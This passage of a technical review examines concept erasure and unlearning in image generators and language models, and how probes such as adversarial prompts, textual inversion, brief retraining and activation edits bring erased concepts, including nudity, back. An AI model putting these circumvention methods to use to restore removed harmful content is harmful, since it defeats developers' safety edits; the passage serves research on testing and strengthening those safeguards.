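That result does not carry over to every concept. A small blue triangle combines three attributes that the model had learned well. When Jeong and colleagues withheld more of the possible combinations, accuracy on the missing ones fell. GLIDE, whose training was meant to exclude pictures of people, failed at combinations that included a person. A model's ability to produce a concept it was never shown seems to depend on how much of the concept consists of parts it has seen elsewhere. A man in a red cape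 is mostly made of such parts, but a particular stranger's face probably isn't, beyond the features all faces share. Mickey Mouse falls somewhere between the two, but nobody has yet measured where.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Language models make the question sharper, because it is often possible to write down exactly how one fact follows from others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can deduce the third with the rule

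$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

(In real families the rule fails for stepchildren, though it can still give the secret away in most cases.)

Wu and colleagues call it *deep unlearning* when this route is closed as well. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts the model knew, $U_k$ the facts it lost when someone erased fact $k$, and $\mathcal{R}$ the rules. The *deductive closure* $\Omega$ of a set of facts is the set together with everything that follows from it by the rules. Deep unlearning requires

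$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U_k,\ \mathcal{R}).$$

In the small example, erasing the target and either one of the other two facts is enough, so there are two minimal sets, and a developer can choose which supporting fact to erase. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method has erased, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. In this example, a method that erases only the target has a recall of one half. *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows.

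For the experiment, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. They taught the facts to four language models, then used four unlearning methods to erase 55 of the facts, one at a time. One method was gradient ascent, which Lu and colleagues also tried on image models, and another was negative preference optimization, a milder variant. The other two overtrain a copy of the model on the target and use that copy as a guide to what to avoid, either in the weights (task vector) or in the choice of words (Who's Harry Potter). The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, remaining once recall reached 80%.

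| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66 | 62 | 77 | 72 |
| Negative preference optimization | 53 | 41 | 69 | 74 |
| Task vector | 56 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13 | 21 | 7 | 19 |

Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost about 160 other facts to forget one properly. Gradient ascent could erase the target alone without much damage, so the damage comes from also erasing the supporting facts, of which there can be more than ten. The damage was greater for other family relationships than for birthplaces and jobs.

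These are small, old models, and Wu and colleagues calculated what a person could deduce with the rules without testing whether the models made those deductions themselves. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also warns that people can piece together a forgotten fact through indirect questions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats the task as a backward search from the target to find which supporting facts to cut.

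A never-trained reference would not pass this test either. A model trained on everything about the family except the sentence that names Wyatt as Camila's child would still have the two facts needed to work out that he is. Deep unlearning is therefore a stricter standard than "as if never trained on that sentence", and the two standards agree only if $D_c$ includes enough of the supporting facts.

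### Knowledge that comes back in the prompt

In Wu and colleagues' example, the model already contains the missing pieces. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the user supplies them. Given a definition or a few examples in its prompt, a language model can often do a task it was not trained on. They call supplying forgotten or never-learned knowledge in this way "ununlearning".

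Their harmless example is about animals. A model knows six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Now suppose a developer removes "tiger" perfectly. The model still knows "cat", "big" and "striped", and the developer cannot take away "striped" without damaging "zebra". A user can type that a tiger is a big, striped cat and carry on asking about tigers. If $M$ is the original model and $\hat{M}$ the one that has unlearned the material $x$, then

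$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + x) \approx M(x).$$

Shumailov and colleagues stress that exact unlearning does not help, because the argument applies equally to a model that never saw a tiger. No unlearning method can do better than such a model. They conclude that developers will also need to filter inputs and outputs, and that these filters will have limits too.

The paper contains no experiments, and its argument is more worrying the less information the user has to supply. If the prompt must contain everything the developer removed, the user learns nothing new from the model, but if one sentence is enough for the model to fill in the rest, removing the word achieved little. One sentence is enough for a tiger because the model in the example already has every part of it. The user would have to supply a long list of measurements item by item if nobody could derive them from general knowledge.

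A prompt can give an image generator part of a concept. Pham and colleagues described Mario in a prompt, and a model from which Mario had been erased added the rest. Researchers need other probes to find out whether what the model added was specific to Mario.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses the never-trained approach for language models whose weights are public. It proposes filtering unwanted material out of the data before training, and argues that the resulting safeguards are harder to tamper with than edits made to the model after training. This is an advantage when anyone can download the weights and retrain them. Shumailov and colleagues' argument still applies, because filtering the training data does not control what a user later pastes into the prompt.

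### "As if never trained" and "cannot produce"

A test that counts how often the target appears in a model's pictures, with zero as the goal, does not measure whether the model resembles one that never saw the target. An invented example, with the tolerances used earlier, shows how the two criteria can give different results. The percentages are for pictures made from prompts that ask for the target.

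| Model | Target appears in | Same as never trained? | Passes a zero-output test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained, can build the target from parts | 20% | Yes | No |
| Edited until it matches that reference | 20% | Possibly | No |
| Edited until the target stops appearing | 0% | No | Yes |
| Never-trained, lacks a necessary part | 0% | Yes | Yes |

The second row has only "possibly" because a model can match the reference on these prompts and differ from it on others. In the third row, the edit has gone further than unlearning, because the model avoids something that a model never shown the concept would sometimes draw. To avoid it reliably, the edited model may need to retain some information about it.

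Alkhatib and colleagues would give up the never-trained standard and set limits on outputs directly. Let $a = 1$ when an output does what the prompt asked and $a = 0$ when it does not. They require

$$P_{\text{retain}}(a = 1) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{forget}}(a = 0) \ge \beta,$$

where the first probability is over ordinary requests and the second over requests for the target. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$, at least 95% of ordinary prompts must work and at least 99% of requests for Spider-Man must fail. A user can understand these numbers, and nobody has to train a second model.

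The formula works when $a$ records whether the model met the request. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest using it with a grader that scores harm, but it fails in that case. If $a = 1$ means "harmless", the second condition requires harmful outputs on the forget prompts. If $a = 1$ means "harmful", the first condition requires harmful outputs on the ordinary prompts.

They discuss three objections themselves. First, privacy law is mostly about how companies use data, so a limit on outputs may not satisfy it. Second, someone has to specify the grading function in advance, though they regard this as an advantage because it forces people to state what harm they mean. Third, the guarantee assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test, and that assumption fails when users deliberately look for prompts the test left out. The third objection is serious for concepts, because objects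 in *EMMA* came back much more often when prompts described them without naming them.

The never-trained standard is also hard for outsiders to check because training records could be forged. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem by Thudi and colleagues showing that, under idealised conditions, a company could produce a log that leaves out the disputed data but leads, step by step, to the same weights as training that used it. The log alone therefore could not prove that the company hadn't used the data.

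The right standard depends on who is complaining. A photographer who objects to the use of her pictures is objecting to how the model was trained, so a model that never used them satisfies her complaint even if it sometimes produces similar images. Disney's lawyers are more likely to object to the model generating Mickey Mouse at all, and it would matter little to them that it learned to do so from holiday photographs.

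## When an erased concept reappears, was it hidden or rebuilt?

A model that draws a church again after the concept was erased may have kept its knowledge of churches, or it may have put one together from stone walls, a pointed roof and a tower. *Residual knowledge* is information specific to the target concept that remains in the model after erasure. *Reconstruction* means producing the target without such knowledge, from component concepts or from information in the input. Both can produce the same picture, so researchers use *probes*, tests that look for the target by means other than simply naming it in a prompt. Papers that report a successful probe usually conclude that the knowledge was still in the model. This is probably true for some erasure methods, but few of the experiments establish it.

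### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit could work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit changes how the prompt steers the denoising, so that "church" leads somewhere else, but the model can still draw churches. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes the model less likely to draw churches under any circumstances, including when there is no prompt. In the notation of the first section, avoidance changes the difference the prompt makes, $\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)$, while destruction changes the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, t)$. ESD's training target reverses the difference and leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged, so it should produce avoidance.

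To find out which of the two happens in practice, Lu and colleagues tested their seven methods with four kinds of probe, generating more than 100,000 pictures in all:

- **Optimised inputs.** Textual inversion fits an artificial word to example pictures of the target. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt, a string of ordinary tokens that brings the target back.
- **Visual context.** In inpainting, the edited model fills a hole in a picture of the target. In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture.
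- **Altered sampling.** One version adds extra noise at every step. Another uses a classifier, trained to recognise the target in unfinished latents, to push each step towards it.
- **Tracing.** The researchers prompt the model with the target's name at successive stages of the erasure and watch how the pictures change.

The table shows the percentage of pictures from six of the methods in which a classifier recognised the target. The last column shows accuracy on other concepts, where higher is better.

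| Method | Name only | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 52.8 |
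| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 52.2 |

The probes separate the methods much more sharply than plain prompts do. Textual inversion brought the target back in 71.2% of pictures after UCE but in only 6.3% after STEREO, which finds adversarial prompts during erasure and trains the model against them. STEREO also did much more damage to other concepts, and a model that has trouble drawing anything will also have trouble drawing the target when probed. But general damage can't explain a gap this large, because STEREO's accuracy on other concepts was still about 70% of UCE's, while its accuracy on the target after textual inversion was about 9% of UCE's.

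An erasure method can resist one probe and fail against another. After RECE, adversarial prompts recovered 7.2% of targets, while textual inversion recovered 58.2%. The task-vector method resisted probes well until a classifier guided the sampling. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of probe.

In the tracing probe, pictures from ESD changed abruptly and became more varied as the erasure of Van Gogh's style grew stronger, while those from gradient ascent and the task-vector method got worse gradually. This fits the distinction between avoidance and destruction. But tracing only shows what the model draws in place of the target, not whether it could still draw the target. Lu and colleagues conclude from all the probes together that most methods avoid the concept instead of destroying it.

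### What the probes bring with them

Textual inversion was invented to teach a model things missing from its training data, such as a user's own cat, by fitting an artificial word to a few photographs. Lu and colleagues fitted each word to 100 pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 such a word is a list of 768 numbers, far too few to store the pictures, so most of what appears in the image must still come from the model. But the list could work like a good description. A model trained without churches could still generate towers, stone walls and stained glass, and textual inversion might find the numbers that make it combine them into a church.

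The pattern in the table is some evidence against this. If textual inversion could build a church in any competent model, it should have done better than 0.6% after gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent may also have damaged the model's ability to generate towers and stone walls, and STEREO trains models specifically to resist this kind of attack. Either method could leave a model worse at churches than one that had never seen any.

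*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a summary of earlier work with textual inversion by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, adds that the fitted words also produced the target in the unedited model. The words may point to a stored concept that the two models share. But instructions for building a church from parts would also work in both, since the edited model inherited its parts from the original.

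Inpainting gives the model far more of the answer, because the hole covered about a fifth of the picture and the model could see the rest. Recognition was 77.7% for the unedited model and between 61.7% and 69.1% for the seven edited ones. Even the model edited with gradient ascent, in which the other probes found almost nothing, reached 61.7%. The most likely reason is that the visible part of the picture helps a great deal, just as a person who has never seen a French horn could still continue the curve of its tubing.

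Diffusion completion is similar, since the original model has usually set the rough layout before the edited model takes over. When the original model ran ten steps instead of five, recognition rose from 42.7% to 62.1% after UCE and from 3.2% to 21.2% after STEREO. The extra steps would help an edited model that retains some knowledge of the concept, but they would also help one that only sharpens whatever it receives.

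Classifier guidance doesn't show the model a picture, but the classifier was trained on pictures of the target. At every step, it steers the sampler toward changes that would make the latent look more like a church.

Extra noise contains no information about the target, so its results are the most informative in the table. Much of the effect occurred without the extra noise. The edited models almost never drew the target with a deterministic sampler, but with an ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step, the target appeared in about 17% of pictures after UCE and 20% after ESD-x. For the extra-noise probe, CLIP also picked the most target-like of 24 pictures per prompt, which raises the score by an unknown amount.

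This makes residual knowledge the more natural explanation for UCE and ESD-x but doesn't prove it, because the prompt still contains "church" and these edits leave the text encoder, CLIP, unchanged. CLIP learned from pictures of churches and places the word near "cathedral" and "chapel", so noise may let the model draw something based on those related concepts.

Lu and colleagues support the noise probe with a proof sketch that random sampling has a nonzero probability of producing the target. The sketch assumes that some trace of the concept remains, which is the point in dispute. Its conclusion is also weak, because almost any model has some tiny probability of producing almost any picture from random noise.

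### Finding the seed for a picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues use inversion, which runs the denoising in reverse, to find a seed (the starting noise) that leads to a given picture of the target. They argue that if an edited model has really forgotten churches, no reasonably likely seed should produce a good picture of a church.

They tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish), although not every method on every concept. For each picture of a target, they looked for a seed, generated an image from it with the edited model and compared that image with the original. The edited models reproduced the pictures well, and smooth subjects such as parachutes came out better than brushstrokes or brickwork.

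To judge how likely the seeds were, they compared them with seeds for ordinary photographs from COCO. Write $E$ for the pictures of the target, $R$ for the ordinary ones and $N$ for freshly drawn random seeds. Their measure is

$$d = \frac{\text{distance}(E, N)}{\text{distance}(R, N)},$$

where each distance compares how the (negative log) likelihoods of two sets of seeds are spread. A value near 1 means that the target's seeds are about as ordinary as anyone else's, and a high value suggests successful erasure. The best result, for ESD and parachutes, was 2.49. Many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one, and some scored below 1.

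Even a value of 2.49 reflects a smaller difference than it suggests. In the example that Rusanovsky and colleagues use to illustrate it, the negative log-likelihood averages 25,900 for the target, 24,900 for ordinary pictures and 23,200 for random seeds. The target is therefore 2,700 above random seeds and ordinary pictures are 1,700 above them, a ratio of about 1.6. The published 2.49 matches the ratio of the squares of these gaps.

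Still, a likely seed is weak evidence that the model remembers anything. For a seed $z$ with $n$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 + \frac{n}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

A seed's likelihood depends only on the size of its numbers, not their arrangement, so you could shuffle the seed for a church into meaningless noise without changing its likelihood. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a seed has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture, so it can hold a detailed description of the church. A model never trained on pictures of churches might therefore pass this test too.

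In a second experiment, they started from unrelated pictures and found several very different seeds for the same target image. They take this to suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. It also suggests that inversion is very flexible. If almost any starting point can lead to the chosen picture, much of the result probably comes from the search for the seed.

### Teaching it again

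Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief retraining would bring erased concepts back. They used ESD or UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the edited models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular new thing from example pictures. The other reversed ESD's training so that it strengthened the concept instead of weakening it. Each took less than seven minutes on one erased object. The table gives average classifier accuracy on the ten objects, in per cent.

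| Erased with | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

(Their text puts the UCE figure for reversed ESD at 59.03%, but their results for the ten objects average 48.80%.)

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased abilities were dormant, but their results at least partly suggest rebuilding. After UCE and DreamBooth, the classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.25% for the original model. DreamBooth's example pictures must have added something, since a model can't recover more than it once had. For golf balls, DreamBooth lowered the rate from 68.5% after UCE to 15%.

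The scores for styles are stranger. The CLIP similarity for Rembrandt was 0.186 in the original model, 0.044 after ESD and 0.870 after DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang attribute the last score to guidance from the example pictures and still count it as restoration. A similarity of 0.870 between an image and a text is so high that the columns may not be on the same scale.

Reversed ESD needs no example pictures, but it does need a teacher, a model whose predictions are used to set the edited model's training target. The published formula seems to use the original model. Using a model that ESD had edited would make little sense, because strengthening its response to the concept's name would push the pictures further from the concept. If the original was the teacher, the probe copied knowledge of the concept back into the edited model.

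Liu and Zhang also propose that a concept was never truly removed if a small change to the weights and the prompt lets the model generate the target again. A model that had never seen the target would often fail this test too, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new things with small changes.

### Pushing on the activations

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these studies and has the most careful controls. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. They compared the original model's activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. They then looked for features whose response to the cat had weakened after the edit, and added the original model's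 values for those features to the edited model's activations.

They tried this on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, with two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. By their criterion, the target came back under at least one rule in 40 of the 67 combinations: 26 of 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

Adding random features in the same way almost never worked. Under the more successful rule, the detector found the target in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for features from another concept. So the effect depends on which features the researchers add, not just on disturbing the model.

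These averages come from test scenes that Shi and colleagues had already used while settling some details of the method. When they stopped changing the method and generated new pictures of cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none for random features. Human raters were more generous, accepting 10 of 20 sampled pictures as showing both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. In the main experiment, the detector also counted some pictures that were not really recoveries, such as cat fur without a cat.

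The controls show that not just any disturbance brings the concept back, but they don't rule out reconstruction. The added values come from the original model, and they can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may be building the cat from this supplied information, and they leave open how much knowledge it retained. Failing to recover a concept doesn't prove it was erased either, because success can depend on the method. For styles such as Van Gogh's, adding the whole average difference between the activations worked better than adding selected features.

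### The missing comparison

The obvious control is to run the same probe on a model that was never trained on the concept. Suppose textual inversion brings churches back in 70% of an edited model's pictures. Researchers would then repeat the procedure on a model trained from scratch without churches, using the same example pictures, number of attempts and classifier.

If the reference reaches 65%, reconstruction could account for nearly all of the 70%. The edited model might still contain plenty of residual knowledge, but this probe would be useless for finding it, because the probe succeeds without any. If the reference reaches 10%, the kind of reconstruction the reference can do doesn't account for most of the recovery, and residual knowledge becomes the leading explanation.

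Even then, residual knowledge of churches may not explain the whole 60-point gap. Removing churches from the training data also removes many steeples and graveyards, so the reference model may lack parts that the edited model still has. The reference model could also outperform the edited one, which would suggest that the edit had damaged some of the parts.

Detecting a small difference between models takes many pictures. With 100 independent pictures from each model, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 65% is about 6.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, the standard error is about 2.1 points. Pictures made with the same fitted word aren't fully independent, so researchers would also have to repeat the fitting several times.

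None of the four studies ran this control, presumably because of its cost. Lu et al. and Rusanovsky et al. used the unedited model as their baseline, Liu and Zhang compared each model before and after retraining, and Shi et al. used random features and features from other concepts.

Two experiments from earlier sections come close to half of this control, which is testing a model that never learned the concept. Ren and colleagues taught painters' styles to a model that had seen almost no art, and Park and colleagues changed the activations of models that had never seen a small blue circle and got them to generate one. Neither study included an erased model for comparison, so they don't show how much of a recovery is residual knowledge. But they show that probes of these kinds can succeed where there was nothing to recover. The full control would be feasible with toy models like Park's.

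### Does the route matter?

A developer who wants to prevent nude pictures may not care whether the model kept the concept or rebuilt it, since the picture does the same harm either way. Rusanovsky and colleagues take the same view when they define a model as having a memory of a concept if the model can generate it, whether from training examples or through generalisation. By that definition, their experiments don't need a comparison model that was never trained on the concept, and the edited models clearly fail.

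## What is there to erase when the harm lies in a combination?

Erasure papers usually treat nudity as a single target, but a nude picture consists largely of things an image generator should keep, such as people, skin and poses. It is nude partly because the clothes are missing. Other unwelcome pictures are objectionable only because of how their parts combine. For example, many developers would rather a model didn't draw a child drinking wine, but hardly anyone wants one that can't draw children or wine.

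### Counting body parts

Most tests for nudity use NudeNet, the detector that found only 57% of the nude images in Liu and colleagues' trial. It marks regions of a picture and gives each one a class, such as "exposed belly", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers decide which classes count as nudity and how high the score must be. Some count the pictures with at least one region that qualifies, and others count the regions, which can outnumber the pictures. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), NudeNet marked more than 1,000 armpits in 1,000 images of naked people generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

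The list of classes can change even within a paper. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) counts four classes on one collection of adversarial prompts and six on three others, adding buttocks and male chests. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine, including feet.

The choice can reverse a result. In *ScaleErasure*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Infinity, a model that starts with a coarse picture and adds detail at increasing sizes. They published NudeNet's detections by class for the 931 I2P prompts tagged as sexual, so anyone can recount them using fewer classes. The table also includes SLD, which steers generation away from unsafe content without changing the weights.

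| Method | All nine classes | Only female breasts, genitals, buttocks and anus |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1,042 | 303 |
| SLD, medium strength | 744 | 201 |
| UCE | 646 | 345 |
| RECE | 549 | 278 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 82 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 46 |

On the full list, UCE removed 38% of the nudity. On the shorter list it added 14%, because nearly all of its improvement came from armpits. SLD looks worse than UCE in one column and much better in the other. (Wang and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to a different kind of model, so the table says little about how well UCE works on Stable Diffusion.)

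Thresholds also vary. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, count a picture as nude if any exposed region scores above 0.45, a low threshold they chose to make the detector more sensitive. Wang and colleagues use 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, because NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower settings. A picture whose most confident detection scores 0.7 would therefore count as nude in the first two papers but not in the third.

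Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, also report false alarms. They attacked their own edited model with adversarial prompts, and NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases. By their stricter test, none of the 118 showed recognisable nudity. Male torsos, blurred patches, armour and puppets had triggered the detector.

This and Liu and colleagues' finding that NudeNet misses a lot but is nearly always right when it flags something can both be true, because they tested different pictures. Suppose a detector catches 57% of nude pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 1,000 pictures of which 600 are nude, it flags 342 correctly and 8 wrongly. After an erasure that leaves only 10 nude pictures, it flags about 6 correctly and 20 wrongly. A better erasure therefore raises the share of flags that are false alarms. That doesn't explain all of Xiang and colleagues' result, since 36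 of 118 is a false-alarm rate of about 30%. Adversarial prompts probably also make an edited model produce pictures that look vaguely like bodies.

Their own test counts female breasts or nipples, genitals, the anus and bare buttocks, provided a viewer could recognise them. It combines NudeNet's confidence with a vision-language model's answers to two questions. On 83 labelled pictures it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 nude ones, and misses like these make their erasure method look more effective than it is. They had also chosen the thresholds on those same 83 pictures, so the test may do worse on new ones.

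All these definitions have trouble with art and medicine. A marble statue, a life drawing, a photograph of breastfeeding and a diagram in a surgical textbook can all show body parts on the list, while a sexual picture of clothed people may show none. Researchers also often measure something different from what they erase. Wang and colleagues describe the unsafe concept to the model as "nudity, sexual, explicit, porn, erotic, fetish" and the safe one as a person wearing clothes, then measure success by counting body parts. A developer who wants to stop pornography would need a different test from one who wants no bare skin at all, and a hospital would not want either edit.

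### One concept or several?

Some evidence suggests that nudity has parts that come and go separately. *Selective Amnesia* ran the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and through version 2.1, which had filtered training data. Detections of female breasts fell by 48%, from 295 to 154, but detections of armpits fell by only 11%, from 214 to 191. That is what you would expect if the model learns about armpits mostly from ordinary photographs. (The figures for breasts are approximate, since NudeNet often gets the sex wrong.)

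The prompt can be a combination too. Chen and colleagues worked with requests for a person without clothes, in which no single word means "nude". CLIP adds a marker to the end of every prompt and repeats it to fill unused space. Each marker's embedding summarises everything before it. When Chen and colleagues stopped the image from attending to these markers, the model drew the person clothed. When they left one or two in place, the model drew the person nude. This is a single illustrated example, but they built an erasure method on it.

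The method is a closed-form edit. For each unsafe prompt $i$ they write a matching safe one, and they take the end-marker embeddings $u_i$ and $s_i$ of the two. They also take embeddings $r_j$ of prompts that should stay as they are. If $W$ is a cross-attention matrix of the original model, the edited matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\sum_i \|W' u_i - W s_i\|^2 + \eta \sum_j \|W' r_j - W r_j\|^2.$$

The edited model should treat the unsafe summary as the original model treated the safe one. With this edit, NudeNet flagged 5.05% of pictures from the sexual I2P prompts, compared with 34.69% for the unedited model. When Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to the keyword's embedding instead, NudeNet flagged 22.8%. The gap was wider on adversarial prompts, at 9.79% against 53.09%. Evidently, much of what makes these prompts produce nudity is in the whole prompt rather than in one word.

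Nudity, though, includes some anatomy that pictures of clothed people don't show. A model trained only on those pictures would often get that anatomy wrong. An edit meant to remove nudity can suppress this anatomy, but a picture of underage drinking has no part that is specific to underage drinking.

### Children, wine and a logic graph

Nie and colleagues define a concept combination as a conjunction of concepts,

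$$m = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_k,$$

such as "kids" and "drink" and "wine". An image theme is a label that many conjunctions can share. "Boys drink beer" has no noun in common with "kids drink wine", but both belong to the theme "underage drinking". In effect, the theme is a long list joined by "or":

$$d = m_1 \vee m_2 \vee m_3 \vee \dots$$

The task is to make a model much less likely to produce anything on the list while it draws everything else about as well as before, but nobody has the complete list. A conjunction also specifies only that its parts appear together, not how they are related.

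Nie and colleagues' method, COGFD, uses GPT-4 to write part of the list. One copy of GPT-4, the Generator, starts from a single combination and builds a graph with three kinds of link. Conjunction links a combination to its parts, equivalence links two ways of saying the same thing, and inclusion links a broader idea to a narrower one. A second copy, the Reviewer, checks the graph and sends back corrections. In one example, the Generator had put "youth drinks beverage" under "kids drink wine", and the Reviewer changed the beverage to an alcoholic one. The Reviewer missed other mistakes, and the finished graph treats wine and alcohol as equivalent and lists "alcoholic beverage" as a kind of wine.

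The training step then tries to weaken each combination while holding its parts still. Write $D(p)$ for how far the edited model's noise predictions for prompt $p$ have moved from the original model's, added up over the early denoising steps, when the layout forms. The loss for a combination $m$ is

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k)}.$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the model's response to the combination moves away from the original. The right-hand term grows if its response to any of the parts moves. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the published setting, the loss starts at 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. If $D(m)$ rises to 2 and the responses to the parts don't change, the loss falls to about 0.914. If those responses also move by a total of 0.1, the loss rises to 1.008, which is worse than no edit. The left-hand term can lower the loss by at most 0.1, so for a single combination,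 any edit that moves the responses to the parts by more than about 0.105 in total leaves the loss higher than it started.

The loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the combination. It protects other combinations of the same parts, such as a child drinking milk, only indirectly, by protecting the parts.

Removing the conjunction links from the graph shows how much the method relies on knowing a combination's parts. In the unedited model, the CLIP score was 33.13 for the target combinations and 31.40 for the individual concepts. COGFD lowered these scores to 22.38 and 29.75. Without the conjunction links, the score for the combinations fell slightly further, to 20.77, but the score for the individual concepts fell to 25.02. Timing also mattered, as the score for the combinations fell only to 30.97 when training was limited to the last quarter of the denoising steps, which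 add fine detail.

### What the tests found

Nie and colleagues built HarmfulCmb to test whole themes. It has ten themes, with 100 combinations for each. ChatGPT wrote the combinations, and people kept those that made Stable Diffusion produce the theme. Five themes concern minors drinking, smoking, driving, working or using weapons. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, smoking during pregnancy, Muslims with pork, and Muslims with alcohol. Whether to erase several of these is debatable. A road-safety campaign might want a picture of a drunk driver, and a history book might want one of a child working in a factory.

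For each theme, every method received one combination to erase. Nie and colleagues then generated five pictures from each of the other 99, or 495 in all, and people judged whether they showed the theme. COGFD left fewer such pictures than ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, SalUn or Kumari and colleagues' method on all ten themes. (SalUn changes only the weights that respond most to the target.)

The comparison favours COGFD in two ways. First, COGFD could expand its one example into a whole graph, while the other methods had only the example. UCE can erase many targets at once, so a fairer test would have given it the same list. Second, GPT-4 wrote the graph and ChatGPT wrote the test, so the two may use similar phrasings. The result shows that a list of paraphrases helps, but it is weak evidence on whether COGFD's loss is better than the alternatives.

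A second experiment gives more detail on the loss. Nie and colleagues erased 100 pairings of an object and a painting style, one at a time, such as a cat in sketch style. They then asked for other pairings and used classifiers to check for the right object and the right style. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shared" means that the requested pairing had that object or style in common with the erased one.

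| Method | Object, shared | Object, nothing shared | Style, shared | Style, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

Most of the older methods removed the pairing of cats with the sketch style by damaging one or both of its parts. Forget-Me-Not damaged cats, SalUn damaged the sketch style, and ESD damaged both. COGFD mostly preserved cats in other styles and sketches of other things.

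The edits went further than the task required. Nie and colleagues trained each model until the classifiers found neither the object nor the style in pictures of the erased pairing. A model asked for "a cat in sketch style" could have avoided the combination by producing a cat in watercolour or a sketch of a dog, and either would have stayed closer to the request. COGFD also didn't fully separate combinations from their parts. In every method, the CLIP scores of a combination and its parts tended to fall together during training, with a correlation of at least 0.8.

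### Why child-safety guidance separates training data

Child-safety guidance also addresses harmful combinations. In 2024 Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human published Safety by Design principles for generative AI, and several large developers committed to them. The principles ask developers to keep abuse material out of training data. But removing every illegal image is not enough, because a model that has learned from depictions of children and from adult sexual content, each of which may be lawful by itself, may be able to combine them. The principles therefore also ask developers to keep the two apart.

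Separation keeps one part of the combination out of the training data, so the developer doesn't need an edit that covers every possible request. GLIDE's failures with people suggest that a missing part does limit what a model can combine. However, the developer has to give up either lawful adult content or ordinary pictures of children. Separation also depends on filters, which miss some material, and it has to cover any data used for later training.

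### Keeping the parts and losing the whole

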